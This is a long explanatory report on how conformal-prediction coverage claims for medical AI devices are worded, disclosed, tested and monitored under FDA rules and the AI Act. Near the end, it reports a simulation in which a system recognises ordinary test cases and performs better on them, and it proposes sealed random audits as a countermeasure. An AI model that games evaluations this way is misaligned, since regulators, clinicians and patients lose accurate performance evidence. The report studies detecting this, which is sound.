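The documentation for calibrated_explanations, a free software library, includes a guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. The library combines conformal prediction with Venn-Abers calibration, a related method that gives a lower and an upper estimate of a probability. The guide's passage on Article 15, which deals with accuracy, contains a stronger claim than the theorem behind conformal prediction supports.

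| Wording in the guide | What the theorem supports |
|---|---|
| The confidence level corresponds to "empirical coverage on the calibration set". | The threshold rule fixes coverage on the calibration set in advance. The theorem concerns new cases. |
| This is "a certifiable bound on prediction interval validity". | Coverage reaches the target on average over possible calibrations, if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A bound for one frozen system also needs a stated confidence. |
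| It is "a stronger claim than a point accuracy metric". | It is a different claim. A model that guesses at random can reach any coverage target if its lists are long enough. |

The guide's sample code for checking a classifier's coverage doesn't measure coverage. Suppose the software estimates a 70% chance that an applicant will repay a loan, with bounds of 62% and 78%. If the applicant repays, the code checks whether 70% lies between 62% and 78%. If the applicant defaults, it checks whether 30% lies between 22% and 38%. The check passes either way, so software whose estimates always lie within their own bounds would score 100%, however bad its predictions were.

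The guide begins by clearly warning that no authority is bound to accept the library's outputs as compliance. It also gives sound advice, such as reporting coverage for each group and the size of the calibration set. But its checklist marks seven of eight entries as "Covered", including Article 15, even though the guide later concedes that the library offers no defence against the attacks that Article 15 also addresses. A manager who reads only the checklist will wrongly think that the library fully covers Article 15. An assessor who finds similar wording in a file should ask how many new cases were tested and how many errors were found.

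### The case for stating an error rate

A manufacturer could reply that the alternatives mislead people more. An accuracy figure alone can be meaningless, since software that called every lesion benign would be right about malignancy for 95% of the example device's patients. Hullman and colleagues note that the confidence scores of neural networks are generally not calibrated, so an answer with a score of 95% may be right far less than 95% of the time. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people shown one answer with such a score did worse on difficult altered images than people given no help.

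Some research also suggests that showing people confidence intervals reduces misreading but doesn't eliminate it. In studies of Australian students reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

The reply is right that a stated error rate is better than an uncalibrated score or a bare accuracy figure, because someone can test it and find it false. But this advantage depends on readers seeing the conditions, and "guaranteed 95% coverage" omits them all. A well-calibrated probability for each diagnosis could be even more useful, because a doctor could compare it directly with the risk at which she would order a biopsy. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that those probabilities were calibrated.

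### The example device's claim in plain numbers

Kladny and colleagues call for communication standards that make clear what to expect from a conformal system in use. One approach is to use natural frequencies, which are counts out of a stated number of people. For the test of the example device on 1,000 new lesions, the label could read:

> We tested this software on 1,000 patients, each with one skin lesion, chosen at random from eligible patients at three US clinics. The list included the confirmed diagnosis for 951 patients but not for the other 49. Fifty patients had cancer, and the list included the confirmed diagnosis for all of them. Because we tested so few cancers, the software could still miss up to 7 in every 100. The list also named a cancer for 570 of the 950 patients who did not have one. Of every 100 patients whose list named a cancer, about 8 had cancer. A list that names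 no cancer does not rule cancer out. Results may be worse at clinics with different patients or cameras. We tested too few patients with dark skin to give a separate figure. This test did not measure whether doctors make better decisions with the software.

Instead of citing "95% confidence", a note can explain that the limit of 7 in 100 comes from a method that sets the limit too low in at most one out of 40 such tests. The label no longer mentions the 95% target, a software setting of little use to a doctor.

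### A comprehension test

The new wording looks clearer, but only a test can show whether doctors understand it. A regulator could require one before approving the label. The manufacturer would recruit people from each group of intended readers, such as family doctors and clinic managers, and let them consult the label while answering questions. To avoid the objection raised against Hoekstra and colleagues' survey, the test should mix true and false statements and allow the answer "the label doesn't tell me".

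| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "Most patients in the test whose list named a cancer did not have one." | True |
| "In the test, the list left out the confirmed diagnosis for 49 patients." | True |
| "If the list names no cancer, I can rule cancer out." | False |
| "Results will be the same at any clinic." | False |
| "For the patient in front of me, there is a 95% chance that the list is right." | The label doesn't tell me |
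| "The software works equally well for patients with dark skin." | The label doesn't tell me |
| "Doctors who use the software miss fewer cancers." | The label doesn't tell me |
| "The regulator has confirmed that the software is 95% accurate." | The label doesn't tell me |

Participants should also see a few sample lists and choose what to do next, because a doctor may answer the questions correctly and still send a patient home too readily. A randomly chosen second group should get the original wording, "guaranteed 95% coverage", to show whether the rewrite helps.

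The regulator should set the pass mark in advance and make it strictest for the most dangerous misreading, which is that a list that names no cancer rules cancer out. It might ask for 95% confidence that at most 10% of intended users believe this. The arithmetic is the same as for missed cancers, so the label passes if none of 29 doctors accepts the statement, or if at most four of 89 do. After a failure, the manufacturer should revise the label and test it on new people, with a limit on the number of attempts. If doctors still accept the statement, the manufacturer should change the display, for instance by printing "cancer not ruled out" beneath every list that names no cancer.

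## Decide what must be disclosed about the calibration data

The label for doctors leaves out most of what an assessor needs. Two devices could carry the same label even if one manufacturer calibrated on 1,000 patients and the other on 200 patients with five photographs each. The assessor can't tell them apart from the coverage figure, so the manufacturer must disclose facts about the calibration data as well as the result.

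A disclosure is worth requiring if a false or exaggerated claim could pass unnoticed without it. That test gives ten items.

| Disclosure | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| The exact guarantee, with its formula in words | A promise about the average calibration, presented as a promise about this device |
| What the probability averages over | An average over all patients, presented as a figure for cancers |
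| The number of patients or drives, not just images | A large sample that contains few independent cases |
| Sites, dates and equipment | Calibration at one hospital, years ago, with a camera that clinics no longer use |
| Inclusion and exclusion rules, with a count at each step | A sample of easy cases |
| How experts made the labels, and how often they disagreed | Coverage of an opinion, presented as coverage of the disease |
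| Every other use of the calibration data | A threshold that is too low because developers trained or chose the model on the same cases |
| Coverage and list length by group and true class, on a separate test set | A device that misses most cancers, or lists every disease for every patient |
| Conditions under which the claim lapses | A claim that stays on the label after the device or its patients change |
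| An expiry date | A claim that nobody has checked for years |

Manufacturers should report results as counts, because a percentage alone doesn't show the sample size. A device that lists the correct diagnosis for 98% of cancers may have done so for 49 of 50 or for 490 of 500. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the true miss rate is almost 11% in the first case and less than 4% in the second.

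Any other use of the calibration data is the hardest item to check. Suppose 500 of the example device's 1,000 calibration cases were also in the training set, and the model had learned them so well that all 500 got very low scores. The 951st smallest score would then be the 451st smallest among the 500 cases that were new to the model. Average coverage of new patients would be 451/501, or about 90%, yet the calibration file would still show 49 misses. To find the problem, the assessor would need a test on new patients or a dated record of who used which cases.

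A spreadsheet with one row per calibration case makes most of the other items easy to check. Each row would give the score, recorded diagnosis, patient number, site, date, camera and age band. The assessor can use it to confirm the threshold, look for repeated patient numbers, and compare a random sample of rows with the original medical records. If at least 5% of the rows are wrong, a sample of 59 has at least a 95% chance of including an error, by the same calculation as for missed cancers.

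### What existing forms ask for

The usual starting points are two formats that machine learning researchers proposed in 2018. Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, record why and how the data were collected, who labelled them and what they are suitable for. Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, briefly describe a trained model, its intended uses and its results for different groups. Medicine also has TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for articles about clinical prediction models.

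None of the forms below covers all ten items.

| Form | Relevant items it asks for | Items it does not explicitly ask for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, full submission | Sites, collection dates, exclusions, disagreement between experts, how developers split the data and set thresholds | Coverage, list length, an expiry date |
| FDA draft, example model card | Test data, accuracy with confidence intervals, known gaps, date of the last update | Calibration data, an expiry date |
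| AI Act, technical documentation | Design assumptions, main characteristics of the validation and testing data, signed and dated test reports | Disagreement between experts, an expiry date |
| AI Act, instructions for use | Accuracy, circumstances that could change it, the system's expected lifetime | Exclusions, an expiry date for the accuracy claim |
| Datasheet for a dataset | Collection, labelling, exclusions, earlier uses of the data | How the finished device performs |
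| TRIPOD+AI | Dates, centres, eligibility, sample size, how researchers chose any threshold | List length, when the result lapses |

The word "calibration" can leave a gap in disclosure because it has two meanings. In its draft, the FDA asks for an explanation of "any calibration of the model output". In clinical prediction, calibration usually means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A manufacturer could therefore answer fully without mentioning the 1,000 cases it used to set its threshold. The assessor should ask, "Which cases did you use to set the threshold?" DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the German specification on uncertainty, avoids part of the confusion by treating statistical confidence and calibration under separate headings.

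The FDA's draft also includes a filled-in public summary for an invented product that screens for "Disease X" using heart recordings. The summary is a good model in that it uses one recording per patient, gives results by race, age, hospital and recording device, and converts them into 168 correct detections and 136 false alarms per 1,000 patients. But it omits the dates of the test recordings, the number of excluded patients and how the developers chose the threshold.

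The invented summary also gives a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, who were 75 (0.3%) of the 25,000 people tested. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, that figure would depend on about 15 patients. Detecting the disease in 13 of 15 patients would be consistent with a true sensitivity from about 60% to 98%. The FDA's table has space for confidence intervals, and the agency tells manufacturers to supply them. A count of diseased patients in each group would make the small sample obvious even to readers who skip the intervals.

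### What manufacturers report now

Published documents for AI devices often omit basic facts about the test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examines 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, of which only 505 reported a clinical performance study. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

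Two smaller studies looked at other sets of products. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, and *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan.

| Products | Missing from the public documents | Share of products |
|---|---|---|
| 691 US devices, 1995 to 2023 | Patients' demographics | 95.5% |
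| 691 US devices, 1995 to 2023 | Number of sites | 81.6% |
| 691 US devices, 1995 to 2023 | Sample size | 53.3% |
| 505 US devices with a clinical study | Data on age subgroups | 76.8% |
| 505 US devices with a clinical study | Data on sex subgroups | 71.3% |
| 505 US devices with a clinical study | Study design | 51.3% |
| 168 US devices, 2024 | Race or ethnicity | 84.5% |
| 14 medical AI products | Equipment used to collect the training data | 12 of 14 |
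| 14 medical AI products | Dates of the training data | 11 of 14 |
| 14 medical AI products | How experts labelled the training data | 11 of 14 |
| 20 Japanese radiology products | Complete demographics for tests of the software alone | 20 of 20 |

Where manufacturers did report a sample size, it was often small, with a median of 300 in the study by Lin and colleagues. If 5% of 300 patients had cancer, there would be 15 cancers, and detecting all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 18%. Only one of the 691 devices had an assessment of bias by skin tone. Most of the devices were for radiology, where skin tone usually matters less, but the maker of a skin-lesion classifier would find few precedents to copy.

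These studies count what manufacturers publish, which may be less than they give regulators. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that public records may miss validation studies that manufacturers did privately. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Windecker and colleagues recorded whether a summary described a calibration set, so their figures can't show how often manufacturers disclose one.

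According to Lin and colleagues, the share of devices with a reported assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, but the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. In commercial radiology software, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found no link between a product's time on the market and the reporting of demographics. Assessors therefore shouldn't expect manufacturers to fill the gaps voluntarily. They should refuse to consider a coverage claim until the manufacturer has answered all ten items, even if some of the answers are "unknown".

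### What each reader needs

*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published proposals, describes three kinds of transparency: towards patients, towards healthcare providers, and among developers. For a statistical claim, transparency towards the assessor matters more than transparency among developers, because only the assessor can demand the evidence and refuse the claim.

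The assessor needs the full file, including the spreadsheet of scores, the names of the sites and the record of who used the data. If those raise doubts, the assessor may also need the photographs.

A clinic considering buying the device needs enough detail to judge whether its own patients and cameras match those in the calibration data. It also needs results by true class, which it can adapt to its own mix of patients. In the invented test, where 5% of lesions were malignant, about 8 in 100 patients whose list named a cancer had cancer. In a screening clinic where 1% of lesions are malignant, the figure would be less than 2 in 100, even if the device performed just as well on each class. The clinic couldn't calculate this figure from an overall coverage of 95.1%.

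A local trial can supplement the disclosures. In the FDA's invented example, each hospital first runs the software for a month on some of its patients, or supplies past records for a test. A month is long enough to reveal an incompatible camera or a faulty installation. But a clinic that sees 200 lesions a month, 5% of them malignant, would collect only ten cancers. Even if the software found all ten, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of 26%, so the clinic would have to rely on the manufacturer's larger test for the miss rate.

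Doctors need the short label, and patients need one plain statement, such as "Your doctor used software that suggests possible diagnoses from a photograph, and it can miss skin cancer." A patient who wants more should be able to find the clinic's version online. Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, would be a natural place for it, and the EU review includes a proposal to publish more information there.

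### Objections to disclosure

Detailed tables can threaten patients' privacy. If a public sheet names a clinic and a month and lists one patient over 80 with a rare cancer, her neighbours may recognise her. The FDA already tells manufacturers to leave patient identifiers out of public summaries. Manufacturers can also give years instead of months and replace small counts with "fewer than 10". A clinic would still learn that the group was too small to support a figure. The assessor should see the exact counts.

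Companies also worry about trade secrets. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* gave three medical AI tools transparency scores between 59% and 67%, and named business constraints as a major obstacle to greater transparency. Some of these concerns are legitimate, since a list of hospitals could reveal a company's contracts. The FDA allows manufacturers to leave trade secrets out of public summaries, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to keep them confidential. A manufacturer could publish "two US teaching hospitals" and give the names only to the assessor. But the number of patients, the dates and the exclusion rules would hardly help a competitor copy the model, so manufacturers have little reason to withhold them from buyers.

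For a small company, the cost of disclosure depends on where the data came from. A company that collected its own data should already have most of the entries, because it can't justify the guarantee without knowing how many patients it had and which ones it excluded. The separate test is expensive, but regulators expect it anyway. A company that bought its data may have a harder problem, because it can't disclose exclusions it doesn't know about. The pilot study found that limited information about external datasets was a major obstacle. A company in this position should write "unknown" for the missing entries and make a narrower claim. Regulators could reduce the work by accepting the same disclosure sheet under device law and the AI Act.

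Developers might train the next version on the calibration cases if the cases themselves were published, deliberately or because they downloaded a public collection that included them. Coverage would then fall, as it did when 500 of the 1,000 cases were in the training set. The disclosures describe the cases without releasing them, which avoids most of this risk. A manufacturer could still report only the groups with good results, so the assessor should compare the sheet with the list of groups in the original plan.

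The objection I would expect to hear most often from doctors is that nobody reads long forms.

They are probably right, and the FDA warns that extra information can detract from understanding. It also reports that people find a model card easier to digest if they can open each section as they need it. According to the draft, appropriate information about a device has more than doubled people's willingness to use it. That also calls for caution, because a neatly completed form might win trust whatever it contains. The sheet should therefore begin with the possible miss rate for cancer and the groups with too little data, so that someone who reads only three lines will see them.

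### Data that the manufacturer never sees

A regulator could have an independent laboratory hold the data instead of relying on disclosure. The manufacturer would submit its frozen software, and the laboratory would run it on hidden cases and return only the counts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition software this way. This arrangement would protect patients' privacy and the manufacturer's model. It would also prevent developers from training on the hidden cases and meet the FDA's wish for test data that developers can't reach.

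Hidden data lose their value if a manufacturer can keep submitting new versions until one passes by chance. The laboratory should limit the number of attempts, count them in the confidence calculation and replace the cases regularly.

A shared test set can also give every manufacturer the same blind spot. If it contained only 12 patients with dark skin, no company would have to find out how well its device worked for them. The laboratory should therefore publish the same facts about its data that it would expect from a manufacturer.

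It is better for the manufacturer to calibrate the device and for the laboratory to hold only the hidden test set. The hidden test counts misses on new patients, so it can reveal a contaminated calibration set, whatever caused the contamination. If the laboratory also held the calibration set and sent back only the threshold, developers could not use the calibration cases to choose a model. But the threshold would then suit the laboratory's patients, who may differ from those at the clinics that buy the device, and the laboratory would be assessing a threshold it had set itself.

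### The completed sheet for the example device

The sheet below combines the example device's earlier numbers with invented sites, dates and labels. Clinics would receive the whole sheet, and the assessor would also receive the hospitals' names, the access log and the spreadsheet of scores.

| Item | Manufacturer's entry |
|---|---|
| Read this first | The software could miss up to 7 in 100 cancers. We have too few patients with dark skin to give a figure for them. |
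| Guarantee | The list shows every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the 951st smallest of 1,000 calibration scores. If new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, this procedure lists the recorded diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average. |
| What the average covers | All patients together, and all the calibration sets we might have drawn. For the set we used, we are 95% confident of at least 93.8% coverage. |
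| Independent cases | 1,000 lesions from 1,000 patients. Of these, 50 lesions were malignant, 100 patients were over 80 and 12 had dark skin. |
| Sites, dates and equipment | Two US teaching hospitals, January to December 2024, two camera models. |
| Selection | 1,240 eligible lesions. We excluded 90 with blurred photographs, 110 with incomplete records and 40 on which three dermatologists gave three different answers. |
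| Labels | Biopsy for 620 lesions, including all 50 malignant ones. Majority vote of three dermatologists for the other 380, with some disagreement on 57. |
| Other uses of the data | None. We fixed the model, score and target on 3 February 2025 and opened the calibration set on 10 February. |
| Separate test | 1,000 patients drawn at random at three other US clinics, March to August 2025, with no exclusions after the draw. Every patient had a biopsy or a year of follow-up. |
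| The claim lapses if | We change the model or threshold, a clinic uses a different camera, or more than 10% of a clinic's lesions are malignant. |
| Expiry date | 31 August 2028 |

The test results go in a second table. The manufacturer planned confidence limits only for all patients and for malignant lesions, so it gives plain counts for the other groups.

| Group in the test | Patients | Correct diagnosis listed | Average list length | Coverage supported |
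|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 951 | 2.3 | At least 93.6% |
| Malignant lesions | 50 | 50 | 2.9 | At least 92.9% |
| Benign lesions | 950 | 901 | 2.3 | No separate claim |
| Patients over 80 | 100 | 92 | 3.1 | No separate claim |
| Patients with dark skin | 12 | 11 | 3.4 | No separate claim |

An assessor should notice that the manufacturer excluded 240 of the 1,240 eligible lesions, almost a fifth, from calibration. The excluded lesions were probably harder than the rest, so the threshold may be too low for ordinary practice. The test is reassuring on this point, because coverage was still 95.1% with no exclusions.

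All 380 lesions without a biopsy are labeled benign, so any melanoma that the dermatologists overlooked counts as benign in the calibration set. The test is again stronger evidence, because a year of follow-up would reveal many of the cancers that looked harmless at first.

The list omitted the correct diagnosis for 8 of the 100 patients over 80 (8%), compared with 41 of the other 900 (4.6%). The gap could be due to chance, but older patients have more skin cancer, so the assessor should ask for a larger test in that group. The list also omitted the correct diagnosis for one of the 12 patients with dark skin, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 38%. The assessor could accept the claims for patients overall and for malignant lesions, but should refuse any advertising that implies the device works equally well on every skin type.

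## Keep the claim valid after approval

The claim on the example device's disclosure sheet expires on 31 August 2028, three years after the test ended, but no theorem implies that date. The guarantee covers one frozen version of the software and patients exchangeable with the calibration cases. But over time, clinics buy new cameras, family doctors change which moles they refer, and the manufacturer updates the model.

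The same change in conditions can sharply reduce one product's coverage and barely affect another's. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the same months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a distribution shift in all eight, but their results had almost no correlation with how far coverage fell. A manufacturer therefore has to measure coverage directly, and it needs legal permission to repair the device when coverage falls.

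### When a new threshold counts as a change

Recalibration changes how many cancers the device omits and how many healthy patients get a cancer on their list, even though it adjusts only the threshold and leaves the model alone. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a new threshold could easily do so.

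A predetermined change control plan avoids a new submission for each update. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The agency's final guidance for AI products is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August 2025. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list three parts that a plan must have. For the example device, they might look like this:

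- **Description of modifications:** "Once a year, or after an alarm, we will reset the threshold to the 951st smallest of 1,000 new calibration scores."
- **Modification protocol:** "We will release the new threshold only if the device omits at most four of 181 new cancers and names a cancer for at most 60% of benign lesions."
- **Impact assessment:** an analysis of the benefits and risks, including the effect on older patients and those with dark skin.

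If the new threshold fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the threshold. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one may be illegal.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), which the agency has since replaced with a newer version, includes an example about skin-lesion software. The manufacturer may add smartphones whose cameras meet a specification in its plan, but it may not add a heat-sensing camera or release a version for patients, because the plan covers neither. None of the document's six examples changes only a threshold, so a manufacturer should discuss its plan with the FDA before relying on it for recalibration. A plan may also allow different settings at different hospitals if it states which local conditions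 justify them.

Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that may affect its compliance or that alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning automatically are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start. That exception doesn't obviously cover the example device, which an employee recalibrates once a year.

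*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a more generous reading. It treats changes anticipated in the first conformity assessment as a further reason not to require a new one. In its hospital example, a company recalibrates software that predicts surgical risk, following a plan it declared in advance, and the change is probably not substantial. The paper leaves open whether a change is substantial when a personnel department lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, which is the same kind of number as a diagnostic threshold. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question, so a provider should include recalibration in its original file and treat any unplanned recalibration as substantial.

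CERRE also describes a ward alarm that sets its sensitivity from the surgical software's risk scores. Recalibrating the surgical software could make the alarm less reliable, even though the alarm itself has not changed. A plan should therefore list any other software that uses the device's output.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. According to the law firm CMS, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies. The Act sets no sample size, so providers have to justify one.

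### How many cases reveal a fall to 90%

The simplest way for the manufacturer to monitor coverage is to draw a fresh random sample of patients from a clinic's list, obtain a reference diagnosis for each one and count the omissions. Suppose the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the example device's true coverage from 95% to 90%, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if coverage is still 95%.

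A standard approximation for the sample size is

n ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 150.

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the fall in coverage. Because omissions come in whole numbers, the exact answer is slightly larger. The smallest sample that meets both conditions is 169 cases, with an alarm at 14 or more omissions:

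P(Bin(169, 0.05) ≥ 14) = 4.5%

P(Bin(169, 0.10) ≥ 14) = 80.6%

A clinic that photographs 200 lesions a month could collect this sample in less than a month. To detect the same fall among malignant lesions, it would need 169 cancers, which would take about 17 months if 5% of its lesions are malignant. To get an answer sooner, the manufacturer has to pool cancers from many clinics, and a decline at one clinic may then go unnoticed. Smaller declines take far more data to detect, about 820 cases for a fall to 93% by the same approximation.

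Repeating the test creates false alarms. If a clinic ran the test every month for a year and coverage stayed at 95%, the clinic would still have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A manufacturer that wants to check after every patient needs a different kind of test. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for this purpose. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most one if nothing is wrong, so a large value is evidence of a problem. For the example device, the test could work like a bet that the omission rate has risen from 5% to 10%:

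1. Start with $1.
2. After each omission, multiply the money by 0.10/0.05 = 2.
3. After each covered case, multiply it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
4. Raise the alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

Eight omissions among the first 50 patients would bring the total to about $26. If the true omission rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) notes that the method is closely related to a sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945.

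If coverage is 90% from the first patient, the alarm comes after 145 to 179 cases on average, which is about the size of the fixed sample. If coverage is only 80%, the average drops to between 31 and 39 cases.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the bettor has only about $0.0002 left after 500 patients with the expected 25 omissions. If coverage then fell to 90%, the bettor would need about 400 extra cases to recover that loss, so the manufacturer should restart the test regularly. With 12 restarts a year, an alarm level of $240 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. Second, if the omission rate rises only to 7%, the money still tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. A periodic large sample is better for detecting such small declines.

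Conformal test martingales are the bets on ranks described earlier as a test for a mismatch. They track the scores instead of the omissions, so they can notice scores creeping upwards before many of them cross the threshold. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes how to turn ranks into the numbers on which the bettor bets:

1. Find the rank of the new patient's score among all the scores so far, including the new one, from smallest to largest.
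2. Subtract one, add a random number between 0 and 1, and divide by the number of scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the result, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the money by a factor that averages one under exchangeability, such as 0.5 + p. This factor bets that scores are rising.
4. Raise the alarm at $20, as before.

If a new score is higher than about 90% of the earlier ones, the money grows by about 40%. But each new patient's score joins the comparison group, so once most of the scores come from after the change, further high scores no longer look unusual. If the monitor stops signaling a problem, that is therefore weak evidence that the device has recovered.

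*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls conformal monitoring blunt because these methods react only after lists have grown longer, and because they don't identify the kind of change or the patients affected. The first objection is too broad, since a martingale that uses the scores of confirmed diagnoses doesn't depend on list length. The second is fair, so a manufacturer should run separate monitors for cancers and for important groups, with a stricter alarm level for each.

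These monitors also rely on assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that the monitored scores may depend on one another, which breaks the exchangeability that the monitor needs. For example, several photographs of one patient could cause a false alarm, so the manufacturer should enter each patient only once.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. Their method corrects the threshold after every case instead of raising an alarm. It keeps a working error rate αₜ, which starts at the target α, and updates it by the rule

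αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an omission and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, an omission lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which makes the next list longer or leaves it unchanged. Each covered case raises the rate by 0.00025.

The working rate can't drift far below zero or above one, because at those extremes the system lists everything or nothing. The total of all the corrections is therefore limited, which gives a guarantee without any assumption about the data:

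|average error over T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With these settings, the error rate over 10,000 patients is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. Over 1,000 patients, the limit is 19 points, so the guarantee is very weak.

Coverage can meet its long-run target and still be poor for long periods. If the device covers 99% of 9,000 patients and only 59% of the next 1,000, its average is exactly 95%. Those 1,000 patients may all have come in the weeks after a camera change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) explains that omissions can be frequent when the data drift quickly and the threshold still reflects older cases. It also shows why a running average from a single starting date can miss changes that come and go. For example, coverage of 98% every winter and 92% every summer can still average 95% over the year.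 The manufacturer should therefore check shorter periods as well.

This method suits tasks where the correct answer is known within minutes, such as forecasting electricity demand. For a skin-lesion device, it would give a hospital a threshold that nobody had tested, and the change control plan would have to limit how far the threshold could move. An assessor shouldn't accept the long-run average as evidence of how well the device is detecting cancers this month.

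### When diagnoses arrive late or never

Biopsy results arrive within weeks, but confirming that an unbiopsied mole is harmless may take a year of follow-up. If a new camera reduces coverage in January, complete figures for January's patients won't exist until the following January. An adaptive threshold would rely on the same delayed results.

Using only the biopsied lesions would be faster but misleading, because doctors rely partly on the device's lists when choosing which lesions to biopsy. For a better early warning, several dermatologists can review a random sample of lesions within a month, without seeing the device's output. Follow-up can later correct their diagnoses.

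Some patients will never return for a diagnosis. Suppose the manufacturer samples 300 patients, obtains diagnoses for 270 and finds 14 omissions. The omission rate in the sample is at least 14/300, or 4.7%, and could be as high as 44/300, or 14.7%, if the device failed on all 30 patients without a diagnosis. The manufacturer should report both figures. Some monitors for undiagnosed cases estimate errors with a second model, according to *The Premise Is the Problem*, but that model can become outdated too, so its alarms are best used to decide where to collect diagnoses first.

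### A claim with an expiry date

John deVadoss of the InterWork Alliance proposes building these conditions into the claim. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, published in October 2026, a conformance claim is a failure rate that holds for a stated mixture of situations, at a stated confidence, until a stated date. It also names the exact configuration, the monitoring plan and a fallback, such as doctors working without the device. The claim ends when the monitor raises an alarm, the configuration changes or the period runs out, and the fallback takes over. Any recalibration would end the claim, which is stricter than the FDA's system or the AI Act.

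The company using the system declares the mixture, so it has a reason to exaggerate the share of easy cases. deVadoss would charge it a penalty that grows as the declaration departs from actual use. He simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of situation and a failure limit of 5%. Systems over the limit passed 45.7% of the time without a penalty, and 0.2% of the time when the penalty's weight was ten times the value of certification. A large penalty limits how much failure a false declaration can hide, although no finite penalty makes companies perfectly honest.

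A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss proposes auditing cases drawn from real use. The auditor picks the cases at random in advance and publishes a sealed record of the choice, which nobody can read or alter. An independent expert judges the outcomes afterwards, and the auditor then opens the record. In the simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every ordinary test case and failed 60% less often on them. It passed the ordinary audit 74.3% of the time and the sealed audit 0.2% of the time. A lesion classifier is unlikely to recognise a test, but its manufacturer might, so the sealed audit is still useful.

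Repeated certification gives a bad product more chances to pass. deVadoss compared three ways of setting the permitted error over 24 rounds of 400 cases each. The table shows the results when the unacceptable systems failed at exactly the 5% limit.

| Method | Acceptable systems that passed | Chance of at least one false pass in 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% |
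| Use the same permitted error each time | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing, which adds to the error budget after a pass and reduces it after a failure | 92% | 34% |

Halving is the safest but soon becomes impractical. If the example device started with a permitted error of 2.5%, less than 0.2% would remain for its fifth certification, and supporting a 5% limit would take 126 cancers with no omissions. deVadoss presents the choice among the three as a trade-off and recommends none. Alpha-investing keeps approving good systems while roughly limiting the expected share of certificates that are false, which he says is arguably what a regulator cares about. But in this simulation, using the same permitted error each time gave fewer false passes and approved slightly more good systems. The case for alpha-investing therefore depends on its proven guarantee, which would matter more if most applicants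 were unacceptable.

The last simulation included the burden of using the fallback. After 1,000 cases, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 8% or 20%, while the fallback failed 1% of the time. The monitor always detected the larger rise, after 55 cases on average, but it detected the smaller one in only 45% of runs. Withdrawing the system always reduced failures. It reduced total harm only if the burden of using the fallback for one case was less than the harm of the failures it prevented, which for the larger rise meant less than 0.19 of the harm of one failure. A regulator that counts only failures will always favour withdrawal, even when waiting for a specialist harms patients more than the prevented failures would have.

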